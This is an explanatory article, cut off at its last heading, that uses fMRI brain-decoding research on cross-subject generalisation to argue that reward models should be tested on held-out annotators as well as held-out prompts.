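# Cross-subject generalisation in fMRI decoding as a test for AI reward models

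## Models of brain scans and models of preferences

Cross-subject generalisation is a model's ability to work on people whose data it was not trained on. Neuroscientists study it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. A model trained on one person's scans can perform well on new scans of that person and badly on scans of someone else, so testing a model only on the people it learned from does not show how well it will work on others.

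AI developers face a version of this question with reward models. A reward model learns from people's judgements of AI outputs and then scores new outputs, usually for use in further training. The judgements come from a limited pool of annotators, while the finished system serves a much larger public. The model may have learned what people in general prefer or the habits of those annotators. Brain researchers have worked on the same ambiguity for years and have ways to measure it. The comparison is about how to test a model, so it does not depend on proposals to train AI on brain data.

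### What a scan records

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and records a signal from each every couple of seconds. A typical dataset from a 3-tesla scanner has about 100,000 voxels, according to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025).

fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, they use more oxygen, and more blood flows to the region. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* that local blood flow rises by 30–50% while oxygen consumption rises by only 10–15%. This leaves the blood in the region richer in oxygen, which strengthens the magnetic signal. The signal typically rises by only 0.6–0.8%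 from baseline and peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity, so a scan mostly reflects what the person saw or heard several seconds earlier.

That delay differs from person to person and from day to day. *BOLD response delays represent local cortical processing* reports an average delay of 4.9 seconds in the primary visual cortex, with a range of 3.6 to 5.6 seconds across sessions and participants. Scans are also noisy, because small head movements distort the image, and heartbeat and breathing change the blood supply to the whole brain. Bandettini (2026), in *Basics of fMRI Part 1*, charts how the signal changes after a single deep breath. People differ in how still they lie, how they breathe, and the fine layout of their brains. A model fitted to one person's scans can pick up all of this along with what it was supposed to learn.

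### Few people, many hours

Researchers can deal with noise by collecting more data, but scanner time is expensive. Decoding researchers mostly use it to scan a few people for many hours rather than many people for an hour each.

The Natural Scenes Dataset is a widely used example. Eight people looked at photographs during 30–40 scan sessions over a year, and together they saw 70,566 distinct images (Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, 2022, *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*). *Extensive sampling for complete models of individual brains*, by Naselaris, Allen and Kay, three of the researchers involved, explains the reasoning behind such designs. They wanted tens of thousands of images because modern machine-learning methods need that many examples. Showing them all to one person would have taken eight years. Spreading them over a large group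 would have meant combining brains whose fine organisation differs, and averaging across such brains leaves only the coarsest patterns.

Naselaris and colleagues also make the bolder claim that a complete model of one brain would come close to describing most others. They cite features of the visual system, such as its map of the visual field and its face-selective areas, that recur across people and largely across species. They concede that it is still an open question whether generalising from so few cases works in cognitive neuroscience. As a check, they propose scanning a second or third person just long enough to test the first person's model, "tweaking it to account for local differences". How well this check could support their claim depends heavily on how much tweaking the model needs.

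Speech decoding improves with more hours of data per person. Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, used scans of eight people listening to stories. For each scan, their decoder ranked about 2,000 snippets of text by how well they matched the brain activity. The right snippet was in the top ten 27% of the time for the three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, and 6% of the time for the five with about four hours. Hours alone may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups were different people. But accuracy also rose as the team trained on more data from the same person, and it had not levelled off at 13.5 hours. One decoder trained on several people together did no better than a separate decoder for each person.

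A drawback of intensively scanned datasets is that their samples are narrow. They often have fewer than ten participants, and Kupers, Knapen and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of intensive human neuroimaging*, point out that these people are rarely chosen at random. Researchers may screen for people who lie still, stay awake and produce reliable signals, and they tend to recruit people who live near the scanner. Many laboratories then reuse the same few public datasets, so anything unusual about those participants can affect many published studies.

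### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model takes a stimulus and predicts the brain activity it evokes. The researcher first describes the stimulus with numbers, or features, such as whether a face is on the screen or how much motion there is. A regression then finds, for every voxel separately, how much each feature contributes to the signal. To handle the blood-flow delay, Dupré la Tour and colleagues enter each feature several times, shifted by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds:

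predicted signal in voxel v at time t = Σ w(v, k, d) × x(k, t − d)

Here x(k, t − d) is feature k's value d seconds before time t, w is the fitted regression weight for that voxel, feature and delay, and the sum runs over all features and delays. A voxel that responds to faces would get a large weight for the face feature at a delay of four or six seconds. The weights are specific to one person's voxels, and researchers usually fit a new set for each person they scan.

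In *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) built such a model from the Natural Scenes Dataset. For its features, they used a language model to turn a written caption of each photograph into a list of numbers. They then tried the fitted model on sentences that didn't describe any photograph in the experiment, such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera" and "A view of a beautiful landscape". The model predicted stronger activity in areas already known to respond to faces and bodies for sentences about people, and in the known place areas for sentences about places.

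A decoding model, or decoder, works in the other direction, using brain activity to predict what the person saw, heard, felt or chose. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, scanned six people while they watched short videos and trained a linear model to predict the numerical features of each video's caption from the scans. A search procedure then repeatedly changed words in a draft sentence until the sentence's features matched the decoded ones. The descriptions identified the right video out of 100 candidates about half the time, against 1% for guessing. Part of that accuracy came from averaging the test scans over five repetitions of each video, which reduces noise. The test videos were new to the decoder, but the test scans came from the same six people as the training scans.

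### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models are used for questions that have no answer key, such as which of two poems is better. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses between them. Some interfaces allow finer answers. One that Anthropic used for early Claude models had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that almost every developer reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response.

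The reward model itself is usually a language model altered so that it returns a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Training applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's recorded choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, in which case training shifts the two scores towards each other. Over many comparisons,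 training produces scores that reproduce the annotators' choices as closely as the model allows.

The formula does not identify the annotator, so the scores can't distinguish a divided group from a nearly indifferent one. If 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, the best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is about 1. It is also about 1 if all 100 people are nearly indifferent and each would pick A 73 times out of 100. Lambert notes that, besides helpfulness or honesty, the score reflects the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the interface the annotator used.

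Developers then use the score to train the AI system, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm usually also penalises the system for drifting too far from its starting version. Some developers also have the system write several responses to a prompt, then train it on the one with the highest score. Either way, the AI system gets rewarded for quirks that the reward model picked up from its annotators, whereas a brain decoder's errors mostly affect only its own output.

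### Overfitting to items and overfitting to people

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold in other data. *Deep sampling and individual differences in fMRI* (Walsh and Morgan, 2026) describes this as fitting "sample specific characteristics (i.e. noise)". An overfitted model has high accuracy on its training data but low accuracy on new data. Models with many adjustable weights, including both brain models and reward models, are the most prone to overfitting.

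The usual safeguard is to hold back some items from training, such as photographs or prompts, and test only on those. This catches overfitting to particular items, because a decoder that has memorised the noise in its training scans will fail on new photographs, and a reward model that has memorised its training comparisons will fail on new prompts.

Overfitting to particular people can survive that test. A model overfits to individuals when part of what it has learned holds for the people in the training data and fails for others in the population it is meant to serve. Its accuracy then stays high on new items from familiar people and drops when new people respond to those same items. Imagine a reward model that predicts 85% of its training choices, 75% of the same annotators' choices on new prompts, and 62% of new annotators' choices on those new prompts. The fall from 85 to 75 comes from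 the items. The fall from 75 to 62 comes from the people, and a developer who tested only on new prompts would never see it. (Some of the second fall may reflect real disagreement between people, which enters a reward model through the labels and a brain decoder through the scans it receives as input.)

Dupré la Tour and colleagues write that results from their framework generalise to new participants because researchers fit and test a model in each person, repeating the whole experiment every time. That is a good argument for a finding, such as that a certain region responds to the meaning of a scene. It does not show that weights fitted to one brain can predict the activity of another, because each set of weights is tested only on the person it was fitted to. Pooling data from several people does not automatically solve this problem. Jalouzot and colleagues suspect that their larger decoders,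 trained on several people at once, could overfit to noise specific to each person.

The comparison between brain scans and preferences rests on three matches:

| Brain-scan study | Reward-model training |
|---|---|
| Subject (the person in the scanner) | Annotator |
| Stimulus | Prompt with its responses |
| Scan session | Labelling session |

The last row matters because people vary over time as well as from one another. Blood-flow delays change between sessions, and Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, so a single session gives only a sample of one person's responses.

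There are also reasons to be careful with the table. A reward model looks more like an encoding model than a decoder, since it starts from the item and predicts the person's response. Brain researchers usually fit separate weights for each subject, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula gives each item one score shared by all annotators. Brains also differ in anatomy and blood supply, and these differences have no obvious counterpart in people's opinions of a poem. The question to be tested is whether the correspondence is close enough for results about scans to be evidence about preferences.

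## Splitting the data by person

A test score describes how well a model does on data that resemble the test data, so its meaning depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. They usually use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into several portions, or folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once.

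Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) say in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that folds should be chosen so that the test data differ from the training data in the same way as the data the model will be used on. A model that will diagnose new patients should therefore be tested on people who are absent from the training data. That split can be badly misleading for a model that will follow one patient over the years, which should be tested on that patient's later records.

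### What to hold out

The simplest way to split a brain-scan dataset is by trial, meaning one presentation of one stimulus. Researchers shuffle the trials and set some aside for testing. This usually inflates the score more than other splits do. The blood-flow response to one photograph is often still under way when the next appears, so a test trial shares some of its signal with the training trials on either side. It also shares the person's head position and alertness with them.

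Holding out whole runs, which are unbroken stretches of scanning that usually last a few minutes, avoids this overlap. But many experiments show each photograph several times, so the same one can appear in both a training run and a test run. Splitting by stimulus prevents this by keeping every presentation of a photograph on the same side of the split. Horikawa's video decoder was tested this way, with new videos and the same six people. Near-copies also need attention, since two frames from one film are separate files but almost the same stimulus.

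Splitting by person puts all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set, but the same stimuli can appear in both. If ten people watched the same film, a decoder trained on nine of them has learned from every scene before researchers test it on the tenth.

| Split by | New in the test data | Often still in common with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | One measurement | Person, stimulus, run |
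| Run | A stretch of scanning | Person, stimulus |
| Stimulus | The stimulus | Person, run |
| Person | The person | Stimulus |

Reward-model developers have the same options. They can hold out single labels, labelling sessions, prompts or annotators.

### Crossing people with items

Splitting by person and by item at once produces four test sets. The table shows them for the imaginary reward model from the previous section, which predicted 85% of its training choices. The two numbers for familiar prompts are new, and also invented:

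| | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar annotators | 80% | 75% |
| New annotators | 70% | 62% |

The 85% is the model's accuracy on its own training labels, and the 80% is its accuracy on answers withheld from training. If four people judged the same pair of responses, for example, the developer withholds one person's answer and trains on the other three, along with that person's answers to other prompts. The training data therefore includes the person and the prompt, but not this answer. The drop from 85% to 80% is the part of the training accuracy that came from memorising individual answers.

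Each column of the table shows the gap between familiar and new annotators, which is 10 points on familiar prompts and 13 on new ones. Each row shows the drop from familiar to new prompts, which is 5 points for familiar annotators and 8 for new ones. If the two drops simply added up, the model would score 65% for new annotators on new prompts, but it scores 62%. One possible reason is that other people's answers to a familiar prompt help the model predict a new annotator's answer, and it has no such answers for a new prompt. A developer who split only by prompt would report 75%, and one who split only by annotator would report 70%. Both figures overstate how well the model would do for a user of the finished system, who is a new person with a new prompt.

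A model may score worse on new annotators than on familiar ones just because the new annotators are harder to predict. They may, for example, answer less consistently, which lowers the best score any model could reach (the noise ceiling). The developer can deal with much of this problem by rotating the groups, so that each annotator is new in one round and familiar in the others, and comparing the model's accuracy on the same people in both roles.

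Crossing the splits uses up data quickly. If a developer holds out a fifth of the annotators and a fifth of the prompts, and everyone has labelled a similar mix of prompts, 64% of the labels remain for training. Another 16% come from familiar annotators on new prompts, and 16% from new annotators on familiar prompts. The test that most resembles real use, new annotators on new prompts, gets the remaining 4%, or 400 labels out of 10,000.

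### How much the wrong split inflates a score

Saeb and colleagues measured the effect with data from smartphone motion sensors. Thirty people had carried a phone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs, and a classifier had to recognise the activity in each of 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds. When the researchers shuffled all the windows before splitting them, the classifier got about 2% wrong. When they kept each person's windows on one side of the split, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all thirty and the largest training sets. The benefit of recruiting more people didn't show up with the shuffled split, because the error stayed near 2% from two people upwards.

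An invented example in the same article shows what goes wrong. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings, and a classifier has to diagnose the disease from speed. With shuffled recordings, it scores 100% because it can learn to recognise each person's speed, for example that whoever walks at 0.4 is healthy. This is easier than recognising the disease, but it doesn't help with people who weren't in the training data, on whom the classifier does about as well as chance.

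Saeb and colleagues then simulated patients and healthy people to check each estimate against the true error on ten more simulated people. The split by person gave an error close to the true one, and the shuffled split gave one that was far too low. The discrepancy shrank as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because it is harder for a classifier to tell many people apart. Of 62 published studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 used the shuffled split. Their median reported error was 5.6%, against 13% for studies that split by person. The studies tackled different problems, so the split may not account for the whole difference, but the difference is in the direction you would expect from the experiment.

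Little warns in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by subject leaves an important problem unsolved. The split only changes what the score measures, so it can reveal that a classifier has learned to recognise its training subjects but cannot prevent the classifier from doing so.

The mechanism applies only partly to reward models. A phone's sensors record the person directly, whereas an ordinary reward model receives a prompt and a response, with no information about who judged them. It could identify an annotator if the prompts revealed who that was, for instance because annotators wrote their own. Otherwise the danger is that it learns habits the whole pool of annotators shares, and those do not become harder to learn as the pool grows.

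In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on brain scans. Their models used functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in pairs of brain regions rises and falls together. From scans of people at rest, the models predicted age, attention problems and performance on matrix reasoning, a visual puzzle test. The researchers first built a test without leakage, then deliberately introduced leakage in five ways and in four datasets.

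Two kinds of leakage did most of the damage. One concerned the choice of features. The models used only the 5% of connections that were most closely related to the trait, and the leaky version picked those connections with the test subjects included. The other was duplication, in which some people appeared twice in the dataset and could land on both sides of the split. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores in a dataset of roughly 400 to 600 young people:

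| Trait | Clean test | Features chosen using test subjects | 20% of people duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Matrix reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Leakage hardly affected the prediction of age, which works well without it. But it made attention problems seem reasonably predictable when the model could not predict them in the clean test. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model with little real signal to learn from relies mostly on the leaked information. The last column probably overstates the effect of repeated scans, because a second scan of the same person would contain different noise, while an exact duplicate does not.

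The other kinds of leakage had smaller effects. Putting relatives in both the training and test sets made almost no difference in the full datasets and raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04 in a group of only twins. Including the test subjects when correcting for background variables lowered the scores. The effects were erratic in small samples. With 100 people, ignoring family ties changed one correlation by anywhere from −0.34 to +0.25.

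Published studies have contained mistakes of this kind. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a 2017 article, later retracted, on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. It had 254 citations by the time they wrote. When other researchers removed the leakage from its feature selection, the model had no predictive power.

A clean split by person can still overstate a model's performance if everyone was scanned at the same few laboratories. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a blind competition to detect autism from scans. The best entries scored about 0.80 on the organisers' private test set, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They scored 0.72 on scans from an outside site that the organisers added later.

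### Why the number of people limits precision

A fair test can still be imprecise. Suppose K people each supply n test labels, and the model has its own true accuracy for each person. Those accuracies average p across the population and have a standard deviation of t. The accuracy a developer measures for one person differs from p for two reasons. The person may be easier or harder to predict than average, which contributes a variance of t². The person's n labels are also only a sample of what he or she might have answered, which contributes about p(1 − p)/n. Averaging over K people divides both by K:

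Var = t²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn)

Collecting more labels from the same people increases the total number of labels, Kn, which reduces p(1 − p)/(Kn) but does not change t²/K.

Take 10,000 labels, an average accuracy of 70%, and a spread of 8 percentage points between people. With 20 people and 500 labels each:

Var = 0.0064/20 + 0.21/10,000 = 0.000320 + 0.000021 = 0.000341

The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.8 percentage points. With 200 people and 50 labels each, t²/K falls to 0.000032 and the standard error to about 0.7 points. A developer who treated all 10,000 labels as independent would report 0.5 points in both cases. The 10,000 labels from 20 people are only as informative as about 600 labels from 600 different people. Even an unlimited number of labels from those 20 would leave the standard error at 1.8 points.

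The developer has to estimate t from data. The spread of the measured accuracies overstates t because it includes the sampling error in each person's score. Subtracting the variance from that error gives a t² of roughly the observed variance minus p(1 − p)/n. With 50 labels each, a true spread of 8 points would produce a measured spread of about 10. The formula also assumes that people label different prompts. If all 20 people judge the same 500 prompts, an unusually easy batch raises everyone's score together, and the formula doesn't account for that error.

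Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, found a similar structure when they studied how much training data a model needs. In their theoretical model of trait prediction, one source of uncertainty shrinks as the number of people grows, and another shrinks as the total scan time across all people grows. In real scans of 200 people for 14 minutes each, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores was 0.33. Increasing the number of people to 700 raised it to 0.45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40.

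Longer scans can still be more economical, because recruiting each new participant costs money. Ooi and colleagues calculate that 30-minute scans are the most economical on average, saving 22% over 10-minute scans. Recruiting and training annotators also costs money, so a developer with a fixed budget would rarely want only one label from each.

### How many people brain studies need

The number of people matters even more when researchers study how people differ. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) looked for links between brain measures and traits such as cognitive ability or psychiatric symptoms in three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. The correlations were tiny, with a median of 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that held up in new people was 0.16.

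A typical neuroimaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that, at that size, chance alone could shift a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction, so two teams studying the same link could reach opposite conclusions. Even with almost 2,000 people in each of the original and replication samples, only 25% of the significant links replicated, and with fewer than 500 the figure was around 5%. Models that combined many brain measures did better, but their average correlation fell from 0.46 in the people they were trained on to 0.17 in new people.

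Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS stands for brain-wide association studies), objected to that last comparison. The 0.46 came from testing models on their own training subjects, which is not a sound way to estimate accuracy. The inflation vanished with cross-validation. Using a different regression method on one high-quality dataset, they found that 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable results on five of the six traits they tried.

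Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) replied to the objection by running Spisak and colleagues' code on a larger and more varied dataset of children from 21 sites, with 64 pairings of a brain measure and a trait. Of these pairings, 31% replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500, and none with 75. They also noted that the six traits in the objection were age and five closely related cognitive measures, which are among the easiest to predict.

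Spisak and colleagues are right that accuracy on training subjects doesn't estimate anything useful, but Marek's replication rates came from new people, so they never depended on it. The remaining dispute is mostly about which traits to study. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, which used scans of the brain's wiring, found that 21 of 58 links could be replicated with an initial sample of 425 people or fewer. Links that needed more than 400 people explained less than 2% of the differences between people. Hundreds of people can therefore be enough for a strong link, but a typical weak one needs thousands.

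These studies try to explain why people differ on a trait, and each person contributes one score. A reward model's average accuracy across people is much easier to estimate, as the example with 200 annotators shows, so its test does not necessarily need thousands of annotators. The larger numbers become relevant when a developer asks whether the model's accuracy depends on an annotator's age or politics. Spisak and colleagues estimate that an association explaining 1% of the variation needs a sample of about 800 people for an 80% chance of replication. Collecting more labels from each person would make the accuracies less noisy, but it would not make up for having too few people.

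### Testing a reward model

The crossed design takes some planning, mostly before anyone trains a model:

1. Collect overlapping labels. Several annotators should judge each pair of responses, and each annotator should judge a broad mix of prompts. If annotators write their own prompts, other people should label those prompts too.
2. Store an annotator identifier with every label, and keep the individual answers. Nobody can recover them from a majority vote. Merge accounts that belong to the same person, since they would act like the duplicated subjects in the leakage experiment.
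3. Set aside a final group of annotators and prompts that nobody touches until the end. Divide the remaining annotators into five groups and the remaining prompts into five groups. All comparisons that use the same prompt go together, as do prompts that are nearly identical.
4. Train on four groups of annotators and four groups of prompts, after withholding a small random sample of individual answers for the test on familiar people and familiar prompts. Use only the training part to decide which unreliable annotators to drop or when to stop training.
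5. Measure accuracy in all four cells. Average within each annotator first and then across annotators, so that a few prolific ones do not dominate.
6. Repeat with the next group of annotators and the next group of prompts held out. Five rounds make every annotator and every prompt new once.
7. Compute the uncertainty by resampling annotators.

To resample by person from a test set with 200 annotators, a program draws 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all the labels of each annotator drawn and recomputes the average accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that reflects the differences between people. Where many annotators share the same prompts, the program should resample prompts as well. With only a dozen or so annotators, the interval tends to be too narrow. To compare two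 reward models, the developer computes the difference in accuracy for each annotator and resamples those differences, which removes the effect of some people being harder to predict for both models.

The untouched group guards against a slower kind of leakage, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model after seeing its test scores. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues cite a brain-imaging competition in which cross-validation scores rose the longer researchers worked with the data. The models with the best cross-validation scores then did worse on data nobody had seen.

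*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with one pair of answers. The test therefore can't separate the difficulty of a new person from the difficulty of a new question, but its margins of error are simple to calculate, because treating the pairs as independent also treats the people as independent. The preferences are indirect, since the users did not choose between the answers. A language model wrote one answer to meet a list of the user's criteria and the other to miss them.

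*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a split by comparison. It proposes a way to train reward models that accounts for how strongly people prefer one response, and tests it on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, 5,323 prompts and 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people. After removing long texts, the researchers shuffled the remaining 9,846 comparisons and set 2,000 aside for testing. They trained on one randomly chosen judgement per comparison and tested against the majority vote.

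This split allows the same annotators and prompts to appear in both the training and test sets. The training set averages about 35 answers per annotator, so nearly everyone who voted on the test comparisons probably also contributed to training. There are roughly two comparisons per prompt. If each prompt had exactly two, about 80% of the test comparisons would share a prompt with a training comparison. The score therefore mostly measures performance on familiar people and familiar prompts, although the response pairs are new.

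Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to compare training methods, so they gave every method the same test and also scored the models on a separate benchmark. But the models' accuracy on MultiPref, 70.9% for the standard Bradley-Terry method, does not estimate their accuracy on new annotators. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random splits and report a margin of error of 0.5 points. Every split draws on the same 227 people, so that margin does not account for the chance that another 227 would have answered differently.

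MultiPref would support a stricter test because it records who gave each answer. Kaufmann and colleagues used those identifiers during training to compare response times only within each annotator. Holding out a fifth of the annotators and a fifth of the prompts would leave about 1,160 untied answers, from about 45 people, where neither the person nor the prompt appeared in training. If accuracy varied between people by 8 points, as in the worked example, the standard error from a single round would be about 1.8 points, which is small enough to detect a cross-person gap of 10 points but not one of 2.

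## Brain decoders tested on new people

Most brain decoders cannot run on a new person because they take a fixed list of one person's voxels as input, and the next person's list has a different length. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the usual selection of visual voxels contains 15,724 for one participant and 12,682 for another. To test a decoder zero-shot, meaning without fitting it to any data from the new person, researchers first have to put everyone's scans into one format, then train on some people and test on others.

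### An early attempt with language

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that turns scans of a person listening to a story into running text. A language model generates possible continuations of the text, and an encoding model predicts the brain activity each would evoke. The decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best matches the scan.

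When the decoder used an encoding model fitted to the same person, its output sometimes followed the gist of the story. Where the storyteller said "i don't have my driver's license yet", one listener's decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". At other points the output was badly wrong, as when another listener's decoder rendered a passage about lighting a cigarette as something being "shot and blown to pieces".

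Decoders trained on other people's scans did far worse than this. Tang and colleagues saw this as good for mental privacy, because it meant nobody could train a decoder for a person who refused to cooperate. That protection lasts only as long as decoders trained on other people perform much worse, and later studies have narrowed the gap by training on many more people.

### From one training subject to 167

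Kong, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the largest increase in the number of training subjects, in *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects*. They used scans of 177 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Everyone had watched the same four films, with sound. The researchers took one frame from each second of film and paired it with the brain activity averaged over the next few seconds, which gave 3,127 pairs per person. They set aside 100 frames for testing and kept ten people out of training.

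Their decoder does not draw a picture. It turns a scan into a list of numbers and compares that list with the features of candidate frames, which come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In training, the decoder sees a batch of 300 scans and frames and has to work out which belong together. The penalty for scan i is:

penalty = −log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ) )

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between the features decoded from scan i and the features of frame j, the sum runs over all the frames in the batch, and τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the penalty. A second penalty of the same form applies from frames to scans. With only two frames to choose between, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry penalty used in reward models, with similarity divided by τ in place of the reward.

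In the test, the decoder ranks all 100 held-out frames for each scan. The scores below show how often it put the right frame first, which guessing would achieve 1% of the time:

| People in the training data | New people | Familiar people | Cross-person gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 79% | 77 points |
| 2 | 2% | 84% | 82 points |
| 20 | 15% | 83% | 68 points |
| 50 | 29% | 83% | 54 points |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 45 points |
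| 167 | 45% | 82% | 37 points |

Accuracy on new people was still rising when the training data reached 167 people, and the researchers raised it to 50% with extra training techniques. The result does not depend on one type of network. Three other designs scored between 34% and 42% on new people. The lowest score came from a transformer, the design behind most language models. A developer who tested only on people in the training data would have seen almost no difference between a decoder trained on one person and one trained on 167.

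The experiment does not separate the effect of adding people from the effect of adding data. Each new person added 3,027 training pairs, and Kong and colleagues also trained the larger models for longer. To test whether the number of people matters more than the amount of data, they could have compared 20 people's complete scans with a fifth of the scans from each of 100 people. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because nobody can collect 167 people's worth of fresh responses to the same films from one person.

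### Which people to train on

Kong and colleagues also varied who was in the training data, and tested the results on two of the new people, a man (Subject 1) and a woman (Subject 2). The scores are again the share of scans for which the decoder put the right frame first:

| Training data | Subject 1 (man) | Subject 2 (woman) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 men | 36% | 25% |
| 50 women | 27% | 30% |
| 25 men and 25 women | 32% | 27% |
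| The 20 people most similar to the test subject | 21% | 21% |
| The 20 people least similar to the test subject | 8% | 2% |
| Both of those groups together | 21% | 20% |
| 20 people chosen without regard to similarity | 17% | 18% |

Each test subject did better with a decoder trained on his or her own sex. But each score comes from one person and 100 frames, so the scores in the rows about sex have standard errors of between four and five percentage points. The differences of 9 and 5 points could easily be due to chance. Even if they are real for these two people, one man and one woman are too few to show how sex affects decoding in general.

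The effect of similarity is too large for that kind of chance to explain. In their introduction, Kong and colleagues quote Subject 2's contrast, 21% against 2%. Subject 1's was smaller, at 21% against 8%. To measure similarity, the researchers compared people's voxel activity during the same frame. For each frame, they gave a point to each of the ten people whose activity was closest to the test subject's, then ranked everyone by total points.

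Kong and colleagues conclude that a large training set works because it is more likely to include people who resemble the new person. That's plausible, but differences in scan quality could also explain the result. Somebody who moved a lot in the scanner has noisy data that resemble nobody's, and would be among the least similar people for any test subject. A decoder trained on the 20 noisiest people would also do badly. Checking whether the same people are least similar to both test subjects would help tell the explanations apart. If they mostly are, the problem is the quality of their scans rather than a mismatch between individuals.

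Adding the 20 least similar people to the 20 most similar did not make decoding worse, which fits either explanation. This result is encouraging for anyone who has to recruit without knowing who the future users will be. Researchers building a zero-shot decoder can't choose similar people in advance, because that requires scans of the new person watching the same films.

### New people, familiar films

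The 45% was measured on people who were not in the decoder's training data, but Kong and colleagues drew their 100 test frames at random from the same four films as the training frames. Because so few frames were held out, about 99.9% of test frames have at least one training frame a second before or after them. Unless there is a cut between them, the two frames show almost the same picture.

When a decoder is tested on people it was trained on, the training and test scans also overlap. The brain activity paired with each frame is an average over several seconds, so the averages for two neighbouring frames share most of their measurements. Much of the test scan, including its noise, is therefore already in the training data. This is the same kind of leakage that shuffled trials cause, and it inflates the scores of around 80%.

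None of a new person's scans are in the training data, so they can't leak information about the test frames. But the decoder has learned from up to 167 other people's responses to the moments just before and after each test frame. It could do well by learning how a typical brain responds at each point in these four films, then identifying which point the new person has reached. The test frames are about 31 seconds apart on average, so it would not have to be very precise. It might even do this without using visual activity, because the films had sound and the decoder received activity from the whole brain, including the areas that process speech and music.

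People's brains respond alike enough for this to work, which is still interesting, but it is a weaker result than decoding whatever a new person happens to be looking at. In the crossed design from the previous section, Kong's test corresponds to new annotators on familiar prompts, not new annotators on new prompts. Holding out one of the four films completely would have been a stricter test.

Kong and colleagues ran one test with new people and new images, using the Natural Scenes Dataset. They trained the decoder on six people and tested it on the other two. It picked the right image out of 300 1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. On two of the people it was trained on, the same decoder scored 49% and 35% with new images.

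Kong and colleagues blame the small number of training subjects. That is probably part of the reason, but the film experiment reached 15% with 20 people, and the two experiments differ in more than the number of subjects. The film scans had been fitted to a standard brain template, so a given position fell in roughly the same part of everyone's brain. The whole-brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset had different dimensions for different people, and Kong and colleagues resized them to a common grid, which matches the outer dimensions but doesn't line up the anatomy. They also tried the shorter lists of visual voxels, stretching each to 18,000 entries, and again got 1% on new people. After stretching, the 9,000th entry could come from different visual areas in different people.

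### When more people do not help

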